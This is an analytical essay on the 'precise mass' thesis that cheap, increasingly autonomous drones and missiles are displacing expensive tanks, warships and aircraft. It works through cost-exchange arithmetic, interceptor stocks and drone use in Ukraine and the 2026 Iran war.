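# Precise mass: the argument that cheap autonomous weapons are overtaking expensive military platforms

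## What precise mass means and what Horowitz and Hammes claim

Precise mass means accurate weapons and sensors cheap enough for armed forces to use in very large numbers. The political scientist Michael C. Horowitz set out the idea in *Battles of Precise Mass*, an essay in the November/December 2024 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that commanders once had to choose between many weapons and accurate ones, and that cheap drones and missiles have removed the need to choose. Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

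T.X. Hammes, a retired Marine Corps colonel at the US National Defense University, has argued since 2014 for the stronger claim that "small, smart, and many" weapons will defeat the "few and exquisite" ships, aircraft and vehicles at the centre of American forces. Horowitz and Hammes agree about most of the technology. They disagree about what will happen to the expensive platforms, and the answer affects a great deal of spending. *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (Hammes, 2025) cites an estimate that the F-35 fighter programme alone will cost about $2.1 trillion over its lifetime.

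### From mass to precision

For most of history, commanders relied on mass, meaning superior numbers of troops, weapons or munitions. In the 1970s, the United States and its European allies could not match the Soviet army tank for tank, so American planners turned to precision strike, meaning finding a chosen target and hitting it with a guided weapon. In the Second World War, fewer than one bomb in five had fallen within 1,000 feet of its target. A programme called Assault Breaker combined sensors, guidance systems and long-range weapons so that NATO could destroy the second and later waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. The public saw this method used in the 1991 Gulf War. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) recall in *Stealth and Scale* that the coalition routed a large Iraqi army with fewer than 200 American deaths.

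Accuracy let the United States buy fewer aircraft and ships. Its air force inventory and its fleet are each about a third of their 1965 size. Hammes (2014) pointed out in *The Future of Warfare* that rising prices cut the numbers further, with the Air Force getting 187 of the 750 F-22 fighters it had planned and the Navy getting three of its 32 planned Zumwalt destroyers.

### What counts as precise mass

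Horowitz has defined precise mass several times, with small changes. The shortest version, from Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* in March 2026, is "the high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with high-accuracy guidance". Two months later, in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, Horowitz (2026) extended the term from weapons and sensors to "potentially even platforms", such as small uncrewed warships. The elements are still precision guidance, commercial manufacturing and some degree of artificial intelligence. The AI can be modest; Horowitz said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon.

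In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that communicate and adjust to one another. Hammes (2016) described US Air Force research in this sense in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, though he has also used the word as many people do, for any large number of drones. Precise mass does not require such coordination. A hundred Shahed-136s, Iranian drones that each carry a warhead and destroy themselves at the target, count as precise mass even if each flies its own pre-set route and none communicates with the others.

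Horowitz counts both autonomous and remotely piloted weapons as precise mass. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. The Israeli-designed Harpy, for example, can circle over an area and hunt for radars. Remotely piloted weapons include FPV drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. Someone can therefore accept Horowitz's claims about precise mass and still doubt that machines will soon choose most targets in war.

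### When is a system attritable?

An exquisite platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle that is very capable, expensive and slow to build, such as an F-35 or an aircraft carrier. An attritable system is cheap and replaceable enough that its owner can accept losing it routinely. Horowitz and Kahn treat "exquisite" and "attritable" as the ends of a scale, and place a system on it by its unit cost, how hard it is to replace, and how many a mission takes.

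Horowitz borrows a definition of affordable mass from Mike Benitez, chief executive of Purple Rhombus, who calls it "the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur". This is a better test than price alone. It makes attritability depend on the rates of production and loss, so the same weapon can pass in one war and fail in another. Ukraine's small drones pass. Horowitz and Schwartz put the country's production capacity at four million a year, against reported losses of ten thousand a month, and the drones would still pass if true losses were ten times higher. The F-35 fails because its maker has promised at most 20 a month in total for all the air forces and navies that fly it.

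The Patriot PAC-3 interceptor, a missile that shoots down other missiles, is expendable but not attritable. It is lost every time it is fired, but each one costs $3.4 million by Hammes's figure, and few are made. Horowitz and Kahn report that Lockheed Martin built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. By 2 March 2026, shortly after the Iran war broke out, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 871 incoming Iranian missiles and drones. Firing one interceptor at each would have used up well over a year's production.

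The Defiant is harder to classify. This 180-foot uncrewed test ship from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA costs about $25 million without weapons or mission systems, which is several times the price of an interceptor but very little for a warship. An earlier Navy design for a larger uncrewed ship, which had to leave room for an optional crew, reached $500 million for the first vessel. Horowitz thinks the Navy could have many ships like the Defiant mainly because yards that normally build yachts could make them. When he wrote, however, the ship was still in sea trials, and nobody had shown that those yards could build copies as fast as an enemy might sink them. The Navy could also lose eight missiles with each ship. If those missiles are expensive and have long waiting lists, they fail Benitez's test even if the ship itself passes.

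### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz does not number his premises, but his 2024 essay and the one he wrote with the political scientist Joshua Schwartz yield four steps.

1. Precision technology has spread and become cheap. For decades few countries could copy the American system, because it took surveillance, launch platforms and munitions together, most of them costly, and well-trained organisations to run them. Commercial satellites, cheap electronics and better manufacturing have since put the basics within reach of Iran and even of the Houthi movement in Yemen.
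2. Armed forces can therefore buy accurate weapons in bulk. Horowitz put a Shahed-136 at $10,000 to $50,000 and an American long-range air-launched missile, the JASSM-ER, at $1 million to $2 million. One missile thus costs as much as 20 to 200 drones, and the buyer can afford to lose most of them on the way.
3. Bulk exhausts defences and sustains long wars. Cheap weapons use up the defender's interceptors and clear a path for better ones, and a country can keep deep reserves of them when a war drags on.
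4. Forces therefore need a high-low mix, with a few exquisite platforms and many attritable systems.

The fall in prices is easy to document. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) puts the cost of a GPS receiver at 0.13 percent of what it was in 1980. The comparison in the second step is weaker than it looks, because it counts weapons without considering how much damage each one does. A Tomahawk cruise missile carries a 1,000-pound warhead, about 450 kilograms. The Sunflower, a Chinese improvement on the Shahed, carries 40 kilograms, according to Hammes. The smaller warhead is enough for a radar or a parked aircraft, but several small hits may not do as much damage to a bridge or a concrete shelter as one large one.

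Why should bulk defeat a good defence at all? Davis draws on a model by the naval analyst Wayne Hughes, who studied missile salvos between fleets. In a simple form of it, the number of defending ships that a salvo puts out of action is

(αA − yB) / w

where A attacking ships each fire α accurate missiles, B defending ships can each stop y of them, and it takes w hits to disable a ship. Suppose that ten ships can each stop four missiles and that two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 40 achieves nothing. A salvo of 60 lands 20 hits and, if they fall evenly, disables all ten. Half as many missiles again turn a complete failure into a complete success, so extra cheap weapons are worth most at the point where the defence is already full.

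Davis also objects that Horowitz's essay does not explain what cheap precision does to mass itself. In the older theory, mass meant concentrating forces as well as having many of them. Frederick Lanchester's equations from the First World War assume that each side loses troops in proportion to the number of enemies firing at them, so fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. A force twice as large is four times as strong, so a commander should concentrate troops. Davis argues that when cheap drones are watching, a concentrated force attracts the weapons that destroy it, and troops must stay dispersed until the short moment of an assault. This seems right, and it narrows Horowitz's claim to the return of mass in munitions and sensors. Large formations of soldiers and vehicles have, if anything, become more dangerous to assemble.

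The first three steps explain only why a force should buy cheap weapons, so the fourth needs separate support. Horowitz says that tanks and artillery are not becoming obsolete, and he compares drones with early air power, which did not end the use of infantry. Horowitz and Schwartz add a reason for keeping some exquisite platforms. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive because an enemy cannot hit what he cannot find, however many accurate weapons he has. They see the two kinds of system working together, with cheap weapons overwhelming the defences and a stealthy platform destroying the main target.

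The exemption applies only while a platform is hidden, and it doesn't cover surface ships. A stealthy fighter may escape detection in the air, but Hammes objects that the F-35 will spend most of its time on the ground at known airfields. The same objection applies to a submarine in port.

Horowitz has since given cheap systems a larger role, though he still recommends a high-low mix. In December 2024 he and Schwartz wrote that precise mass would "complement rather than fully substitute for existing capabilities". By March 2026 Horowitz and Kahn described drones in Ukraine as both complements and substitutes, with some doing the work of artillery, cruise missiles or bombers. In May Horowitz called even aircraft carriers "profoundly vulnerable" and urged the Navy to treat uncrewed ships and cheap munitions as central to its future power instead of as adjuncts.

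### Hammes's argument from 2014 to 2025

Hammes believes that the same money improves a young technology much more than a mature one. Crewed fighters and big warships are mature and drones are young, so he expects cheap weapons to keep gaining on expensive ones.

In his 2014 essay, Hammes asked what else the United States could buy for the price of its planned new bomber. He answered that one bomber would pay for 4,000 Tomahawks, and more realistically 6,000. He assumed the bomber would cost roughly $2 billion to $3 billion, although the Air Force projected $550 million. He also assumed that 3D printing would bring the price of a Tomahawk down to $470,000, when the Pentagon's budget listed it at $1.1 million. With the two official figures, one bomber buys 500 Tomahawks. The expected saving from 3D printing had not appeared by 2025, when Hammes allowed $80 million for a load of 40 Tomahawks,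 or $2 million each. A bomber can also fly again, though he fairly points to its running costs, which came to $164,000 per flight hour for the existing B-2. The choice between one bomber and several hundred missiles is still a serious one, but it is much closer than the one Hammes presented.

Hammes recommended a more moderate change than his calculations implied. He wanted the United States to consider stopping at 600 or 700 F-35s instead of buying more than 2,400, to keep them for the best-defended targets, and to "augment" them with large numbers of cheap systems.

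By 2016 autonomy had become central to Hammes's argument. A drone that navigates and recognises its target on its own has no radio link for an enemy to jam. It also needs no pilot, so a force can launch as many as it can build. Hammes wrote that many such weapons "may simply overwhelm a few exceptionally capable and complex systems". In *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, Hammes (2020) wrote of "mass precision" four years before Horowitz's essay. He described how a new technology first assists the old one, then becomes its partner and finally replaces it. He thought drones had become partners to crewed aircraft, and that airmen should speed up the move to replacement.

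Hammes looked back on these forecasts in the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024) and said the general trend had held, but the speed of adaptation in Ukraine had surprised him. Carpenters there, for example, were building wooden drones with a range of 750 kilometres. He also noted a counterexample. Turkish Bayraktar drones shocked the Russians early in the war, but Russia then organised its air defences and largely neutralised them.

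Hammes goes furthest in his November 2025 paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. He writes that many exquisite platforms "are not survivable in today’s battlespace" and that the Pentagon should buy weapons instead of platforms. Older munitions were short-ranged and unguided, so a ship or aircraft had to carry them past the enemy's defences, along with sensors and a crew. A missile that flies 1,000 miles and guides itself needs only a launcher, which fits into a standard shipping container and stays hidden until the container opens to fire. Hammes would put these containers on second-hand merchant ships. He estimates a total of $130 million per ship, made up of $40 million for the ship itself, $10 million for modifications and $80 million for missiles, compared with more than $1 billion for a new frigate.

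However, the $130 million pays for a magazine at sea, which is only part of what precision strike requires. The Chinese containerised launcher that Hammes holds up as a model receives its targeting data from elsewhere, so somebody must also pay for the satellites, aircraft or radars that locate the enemy and for the links that carry the data. A frigate has its own sensors and can do other jobs besides launching missiles.

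Even in 2025, Hammes's position is less absolute than his boldest sentences suggest. He writes that cheap systems can "augment and, for some missions, substitute for" expensive ones, and he does not propose to scrap the present fleet at once. He would end production of Ford-class carriers at four ships, which would leave the Navy with ten carriers until 2038 and four until 2072. He goes further on crewed aircraft, which he wants the services to begin phasing out as drones and missiles take over deep strike and even close air support.

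### Two naval precedents

A cheaper system displaces a platform, rather than just endangering it, when it takes over the platform's main task and the platform is no longer worth buying for that task. Hammes's favourite example is the battleship. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships and treated aircraft as auxiliaries. By mid-1942 carrier aircraft dominated the Pacific war, and the ten fast battleships that the US Navy commissioned served mainly as costly anti-aircraft escorts for the carriers. Hammes calls the aircraft the small, smart and many weapons of their day. He also concedes that the change took almost 20 years and that the early investment in battleships was correct.

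This was displacement, though it was slow and uneven. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet*, a chapter on the future of American warships, battleships and cruisers remained crucial throughout the war for night actions, shore bombardment and the air defence of carrier groups. The precedent also fits poorly with Hammes's later advice that the Navy stop building carriers. The aircraft were cheap compared with a battleship, but they flew from carriers, which became the new exquisite platform.

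Half a century earlier, the torpedo had threatened the battleship but failed to displace it. Torpedoes were cheap, and a small, fast boat could sink a far larger ship with one. French naval thinkers of the Jeune École, or Young School, imagined swarms of torpedo boats cancelling out Britain's lead in battleships. According to the Hoover Institution account, the Royal Navy responded by hanging nets around anchored ships and building "torpedo boat destroyers", fast vessels that hunted the boats before they could come close. The destroyer developed into a general-purpose warship that navies still use, and battleships stayed dominant for several more decades. The torpedo was still very successful as a weapon, and submarines and aircraft carried it in both world wars, long after the Jeune École's scheme had failed.

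Range seems to explain much of the difference. A torpedo boat had to come within reach of its target's escorts, so an affordable counter existed. By 1944 carrier aircraft could strike ships 370 to 460 kilometres away, and no battleship could hit back at the carrier that sent them. Today's cheap weapons differ in range, so neither precedent can settle the question for all of them. A long-range drone can outreach a fighter or a warship's guns, while a small FPV drone has to fly close to the troops trying to shoot it down.

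### Three claims to test

The mildest reading of the thesis is that cheap weapons complement expensive platforms by adding new abilities and wearing down defences, while the platforms keep their tasks. Horowitz's 2024 essay takes this position. If it is right, armies with plenty of drones should keep using tanks, artillery and crewed aircraft, and keep replacing the ones they lose.

A bolder reading is that cheap weapons replace expensive platforms for some missions. Horowitz's 2026 writing comes close to this claim, as do Hammes's more careful statements. Evidence for it would be a specific task, such as long-range strikes on fixed targets, that a force once assigned to an expensive platform and now assigns to a cheap system, with results at least as good for the money.

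The boldest version of the argument is general displacement, in which cheap weapons take over the main tasks of crewed ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, and those platforms are no longer worth buying. Hammes's forecast for crewed aircraft points towards this version. Wrecked tanks and damaged warships are not enough to prove it, because a force may lose many platforms in a task that nothing cheaper can yet do.

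## Cost exchange: when cheap attack exhausts expensive defence

Horowitz's claim that large numbers of weapons exhaust defences assumes that a cheap attack drone costs more to stop than to launch. This fairly described Ukraine's position in the war's first winter. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NYT* (2023), a summary of New York Times reporting, the Ukrainian consultant Artem Starosiek estimated that shooting down a drone with a missile cost up to seven times as much as launching the drone. By 2026 Ukraine was destroying Shaheds with drones that cost a few thousand dollars, while the Gulf states fired missiles worth millions at the same weapon. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends mostly on which weapons the defender has.

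### The arithmetic

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends on an engagement divided by what the other side spends. With the defender's spending on top, a ratio above one favours the attacker. Two formulas supply the inputs:

attacker's cost per weapon that gets through = unit cost / share that gets through

defender's cost per kill = interceptor cost / interceptor's success rate

Suppose an attacker launches ten Shaheds at $35,000 each and the defender shoots down nine. The attacker has spent $350,000 to get one drone through. If the defender uses one $3.4 million Patriot missile per kill, the nine kills cost $30.6 million, about 87 times the cost of the attack. The defender could instead use interceptor drones, which are built to destroy other drones in the air. At $3,000 each and a 60 percent success rate, a kill costs $5,000 on average and nine kills cost $45,000, so the attacker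 spends almost eight dollars for every dollar the defender spends.

The example leaves out sensors and crews. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, put the price of an interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000 and the cost of stopping one Shahed at about $10,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine spends $10,000 to shoot down a drone* (2026). At that rate, nine kills would cost $90,000, about a quarter of the price of the attack. Patriots also miss, so defenders often fire more than one at a target. Firing two per drone would double the cost to $61.2 million.

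The defender also needs time for repeated attempts. If an interceptor has a 60 percent chance of success, one attempt at each drone leaves four in ten still flying. Stopping more than nine in ten takes up to three attempts at each, and only a slow drone allows that many. The tenth drone still reaches its target, and the damage it does may cost more than any other item in the example.

### What Russia pays for a hit

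Neil Hollenbeck and colleagues applied the attacker's formula to Ukrainian air force reports on more than 19,000 Russian missiles and drones launched between September 2022 and December 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published their results in February 2025 as *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. About 90 percent of the Shahed drones failed to reach a target. At $35,000 each, they cost roughly $350,000 per target hit. The best Russian missile, probably the Kh-22 cruise missile, cost around $1 million per target hit, even though about 95 percent got through.

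Warhead weight matters here, as it did in Horowitz's comparison. The Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kilograms and the Shahed about 50, so Russia pays roughly $7,000 to deliver a kilogram of warhead by drone and $1,000 by missile. The Shahed's unit price is also uncertain, since the estimates Hollenbeck and colleagues reviewed ranged from $20,000 to $80,000.

The cost per hit depends heavily on the share of drones that get through. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* describes a later period in which nearly 20 percent of Shaheds reached their targets, after Russia began to stagger its waves and fly some drones higher. Doubling the hit rate halves the cost per hit, to about $175,000.

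### The price of the drone or the damage it would do

Hollenbeck and colleagues calculate that a defender who fires a $1 million missile at a Shahed loses more than $600,000. The main objection to this kind of calculation is that the cost of the missile should be compared with the damage it prevents, not with the price of the drone. On this view, an interceptor is worth firing whenever the cost per kill is lower than the expected damage, which is the value of the target multiplied by the chance that the drone would have destroyed it.

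Even a $3,000 shot is wasted on a drone heading for an empty field, but some targets justify almost any interceptor. James Page's *Clear Warning*, a May 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes an Iranian strike on 27 March that used at least one missile and several drones and destroyed an American E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft worth about $280 million. A $3.4 million Patriot fired to protect such an aircraft is worth its price if the incoming drone has slightly more than a 1 percent chance of destroying it.

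The objection is correct for a single shot, and a ratio of 87 to 1 does not show that firing the Patriot was a mistake. But the objection fails in a long campaign once interceptors become scarce, because a Patriot fired now cannot stop a later attack, perhaps by a ballistic missile that no cheap drone can intercept. If a defender saves a $5 million warehouse today and loses a $500 million power station next week because he has no missile left, he has made a bad trade, even though the warehouse was worth more than the interceptor. So the defender also has to consider magazine depth, which is how many munitions he has in stock and how fast he can replace them.

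### Money and magazines in Israel and the Gulf

Iran's attack on Israel on 13 and 14 April 2024 cost a reported $80 million to launch and $1 billion to stop, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. Iran combined drones with missiles that night, so the ratio does not measure cheap drones alone. The attack was also brief, and a rich country with rich allies can afford a single $1 billion defence.

The campaign that Iran began in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked it, was a longer test. Kateryna Bondar's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, published by CSIS, covers the first week using data from regional defence ministries and open sources. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on the first day, then made 190 to 392 strikes a day. Drones made up about 71 percent of the strikes recorded between 1 and 8 March. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. At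 $35,000 apiece, those drones cost about $50 million, roughly the price of 15 Patriot interceptors.

Page gives a cost ratio of about 28 to 1 for Shaheds and 10 to 1 for Iranian missiles, both in Iran's favour and based mainly on the Emirates. The Shahed ratio is about a third of the one in the worked example, where every interceptor is a Patriot. The difference would make sense if the Emirates shot down many drones with something cheaper.

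The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days of the Iran war, according to Max Boot in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. At $3.4 million each, they cost about $5.8 billion. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 PAC-3s in 2025, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The News International as *Iran's drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down* (2026). At that rate, replacing 1,700 missiles would take about two years and nine months. Many of the Patriots were presumably fired at ballistic missiles, the targets for which substitutes are hardest to find, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole total to drones.

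The supply of interceptors was a tighter limit than money. The United States and the Gulf monarchies can afford $5.8 billion, but no sum would have produced another 1,700 Patriots that spring. Bruegel's *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026) describes heavy use of Israel's Arrow 3 and the American THAAD, high-end interceptors that factories cannot replace quickly either. Page writes that some stocks were "reportedly running seriously low", which means they had not yet run out.

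Ukraine had already shown that a defender can win the cost exchange with most of its weapons and still run low on the few that matter most. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, by May 2025 Ukraine had kept a favourable cost-exchange ratio against the Shaheds but had depleted its expensive Western interceptors.

The attacker can also run out of weapons. The Washington Institute cites US military estimates that the war damaged or destroyed as much as 85 percent of Iran's drone arsenal and the industry behind it. Those estimates come from a country that was attacking Iran. Iran kept launching drones until 22 April and struck the Emirates again on 4 and 10 May. A truck can launch a Shahed and drive away, which makes the remaining stock hard to find.

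### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

A force without cheap defences pays heavily to stop even a few drones. European Pravda's *Media estimated the cost Romania incurred to shoot down three Russian drones* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Romanian F-16s shot down three drones with three missiles costing about $400,000 each. Flight costs brought the total to about €1.5 million. Romania has since looked at helicopters with machine guns as a cheaper option.

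American forces had the Coyote, a small interceptor that costs $126,500, far less than a Patriot but several times the price of a Shahed. Lasers, microwave weapons and jamming cost much less per shot, but the New York Times report describes their record as mixed and notes that some badly disrupt civilian life. Page adds that lasers protect only a small area close to the weapon and are not yet reliable.

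Jamming has done more in Ukraine than lasers have. A Ukrainian air force official claims that electronic warfare stops nearly half the drones in some night attacks, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, CSIS's September 2026 history of the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. Electronic warfare works by drowning out or faking the satellite signals that a drone steers by. Russia has responded with antennas that filter out interference from several directions at once. The original Iranian antenna had four elements, and some Gerans carried 16 by 2025.

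Interceptor drones became the core of Ukraine's cheap defence. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains how the system works. Radars, cameras and microphones locate and track the Shahed, the microphones by the sound of its engine. An operator launches a small electric quadcopter towards it, and the quadcopter's onboard computer steers the final approach, so the operator needs less skill. Ukraine's defence ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 such interceptors a day in December 2025.

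Ukrainian officials reported that results improved quickly. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said in June 2026 that interceptor drones were bringing down about half of incoming Shaheds, up from 10 percent over the winter (Euromaidan Press, *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones*, 2026). On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that Ukraine was intercepting 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds by all methods combined, depending on the weather (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). These officials have commercial as well as military reasons to quote good figures, because Ukraine has been offering its expertise to the Gulf states. Still, Russia's decision to build a different drone suggests that the losses were real.

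### Russia's answer: the jet-powered Shahed

Russia replaced the piston engine with a small Chinese turbojet. The first jet version, the Geran-3, kept the old airframe, which proved too weak for the higher speed, so Russian engineers redesigned it for the Geran-4. The Geran-4 reaches about 500 kilometres an hour, and the Geran-5, which looks like a small cruise missile, reaches about 600.

Ukraine recorded about 180 jet drones in all of 2025. *A war of drones*, an analysis by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi for the Ukrainian outlet Texty, counts about 350 launched in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Zelensky put the September total at 2,730, of which Ukraine shot down about 55 percent.

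Fast drones are especially hard for interceptor drones to stop, because an interceptor has to chase its target and ram it. A faster target leaves less time for a first attempt and often none for a second. Missiles can still shoot down jet drones, which are much like cruise missiles as targets, as Oleksii Kolesnyk of the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones points out in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Jet drones therefore push Ukraine back towards using the expensive missiles that interceptor drones had allowed it to save.

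The Geran-4 is faster than the ordinary Shahed but has a range of about 450 kilometres, compared with the Shahed's 2,000. Danylo Shynhelskyi of the Come Back Alive Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, explained in Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) that jet drones must slow down on longer flights to save fuel, and interceptor drones can then catch them. Jet drones are therefore most dangerous to cities near the front.

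Ukraine's defences recovered during the autumn. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet drones and neutralised 91 percent of the others, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). It failed to shoot down 255 jet drones and to neutralise roughly 70 others. In early December, Drapatyi claimed that Ukraine was shooting down at least 80 percent of jet drones, and he called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation".

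### Does adaptation make cheap weapons dearer?

The jet Shahed costs $100,000 to $150,000, according to Andriy Hrytsenyuk, who heads Ukraine's defence technology cluster Brave1, in LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026). That is about three to four times the $35,000 in the worked example. UNN's *Jet-powered "Geran-4" proved to be more expensive and has a shorter range* reports that the higher speed requires stronger steering motors, better fuel pumps and a reinforced body, in addition to the engine.

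| Drone and period | Unit cost | Share getting through | Cost per drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, late November 2026 | $35,000 | 9% | about $390,000 |
| Jet, late November 2026 | $100,000–150,000 | 23% | about $435,000–650,000 |
| Ordinary, December 2026, at 95% interception | $35,000 | 5% | $700,000 |
| Jet, December 2026 | $100,000–150,000 | 20% | $500,000–750,000 |

At the November rates, the ordinary drone was the cheaper way to get a warhead through. If Ukraine stops 95 percent of ordinary drones, the two types cost about the same per arrival, and at 98 percent each ordinary drone that arrives costs Russia $1.75 million. These results depend heavily on the unit price. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of $70,000 for the ordinary drone, which would double its cost in the table and make the jet cheaper even in November.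 The "other drones" may also include decoys, and a drone that gets through does not always hit anything valuable.

Adapting the Shahed has not always made it more expensive. Leaked documents from 2022 showed Russia initially paying more than $370,000 for each one. Mass production cut the price even as engineers added better antennas, cameras and radio links. The jet version departs more sharply from the earlier design because its extra speed required a different engine and airframe. One JASSM-ER, the American air-launched missile in Horowitz's comparison, still costs as much as 7 to 20 jet Shaheds. Russia evidently thinks the new drones are worth the money. *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky as saying that internal Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

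The defender's costs are rising too. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* that shooting down a jet Geran costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. Drapatyi said that F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet drones Ukraine shoots down, and that their air-to-air missiles are in short supply. At the $400,000 Romania paid, one such missile costs roughly three to four times as much as the drone.

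Brave1 is paying six companies to develop small air-defence missiles that cost no more than $20,000 to $25,000 per launch. If half of them hit, a kill would cost $40,000 to $50,000, at most half the price of the drone, and the cost ratio would favour Ukraine again. Brave1 is also funding faster interceptor drones, some with electric engines that cost $500 to $1,000, compared with $5,000 to $8,000 for a turbojet. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, argues in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* that engineers can design a fast enough interceptor, but that building it cheaply in large numbers is much harder. The latest missile contracts, signed in January 2026, allow 12 to 18 months, so some of the missiles may not be ready until the middle of 2027.

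## Have cheap weapons displaced tanks, ships and aircraft?

A cheap weapon displaces an expensive platform only if it takes over the platform's main task. A drone that costs more to stop than to launch can exhaust a defender, but that alone does not mean armed forces should stop buying tanks, warships or crewed aircraft. By December 2026, drones were doing much of the killing that artillery once did near the Ukrainian front, and explosive boats had helped push a Russian fleet away from Ukraine's coast. Nothing cheaper had taken over the main tasks of tanks or crewed aircraft, although tanks could barely perform theirs in 2025.

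### The kill zone in Ukraine

Reconnaissance drones watch a belt of ground on each side of the Ukrainian front, and attack drones strike the vehicles and soldiers that enter it. This belt, known as the kill zone, was at first about 5 to 10 kilometres deep, according to The Strategist's *Beyond the front line* (2026). By May 2026 it reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), and neither army could mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose 7th Corps fights north of Pokrovsk, gave a similar depth for his sector in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* and expected it to reach 30 kilometres by the end of the year. The zone has no sharp edge, so these depths are less certain than the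 fact that it has grown.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. For mid-2026, Lasiichuk attributes 70 to 80 percent of the damage on both sides in his sector to drones and less than 30 percent to artillery, and says the ratio has reversed since 2022. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the RUSI figure covers only Russian equipment and Lasiichuk's is one commander's judgement about one sector. Drone hits are also easier to document than artillery hits because drones film their strikes.

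Artillery still matters a good deal, even by Lasiichuk's figures. In May 2026 his corps announced that it would devote more drone sorties exclusively to Russian artillery and drone launch sites, which suggests that it still considers Russian guns a threat.

### How often FPV drones hit

Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on an FPV team in the Donbas, kept statistics on the team's sorties and gives a more detailed count in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025).

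| Result of sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Drone hit but the warhead did not explode | about 10% |
| The team's own side jammed the drone without warning | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
| Remainder, including crashes, misses and dead batteries | about 10% |

The hit rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. Most of the successful strikes were on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. This complicates estimates of drones' share of losses, since an earlier shell may have helped destroy a vehicle that a drone finished off.

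Jajcay concludes that NATO armies would do better with mortars than with FPV drones. One drone sortie cost about $500, so at a 43 percent success rate each hit cost about $1,160. A mortar shell cost less than $100, and a good crew could land one within five minutes of a request, compared with 15 minutes for the drone. But he compares prices per shot rather than per hit. A mortar crew can fire a dozen shells for $1,160, which may not be enough to hit a moving vehicle.

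FPV drones can be a cheap way to destroy tanks even when most of them miss. If one drone in five hits and a tank takes five hits to destroy, the attacker uses 25 drones, or $12,500 at $500 each, to destroy a vehicle worth millions. Paying for the drones is easier than finding enough pilots, clear weather and free radio frequencies to launch all 25 before the tank moves away.

Some of Jajcay's objections are also out of date. He could not remember striking anything beyond mortar range, but a kill zone 20 to 25 kilometres deep extends well past that. More units now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, though the cable snags and roughly doubled the price of a drone in 2025. Ukraine's drone forces reported more than 2,000 hits on Russian targets on each of three days in May 2026. That shows how much the force had grown, but the hit rate cannot be calculated without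 the number of launches.

### What artificial intelligence adds

Enemy jamming caused more failures than any other factor in Jajcay's count, and the most immediate use of AI in these weapons is to get around it. If the radio link fails after the pilot has marked a target on the screen, software on the drone tracks the target and steers the last stretch. Other software compares the ground below with stored images so that the drone can navigate without GPS. Image recognition picks out vehicles that a tired operator might miss. Behind the front line, commanders use software to sort incoming data. One such system, Delta, combines drone video, sensor reports and weapons data into a shared live map. Ukraine made it mandatory for all units in August 2025.

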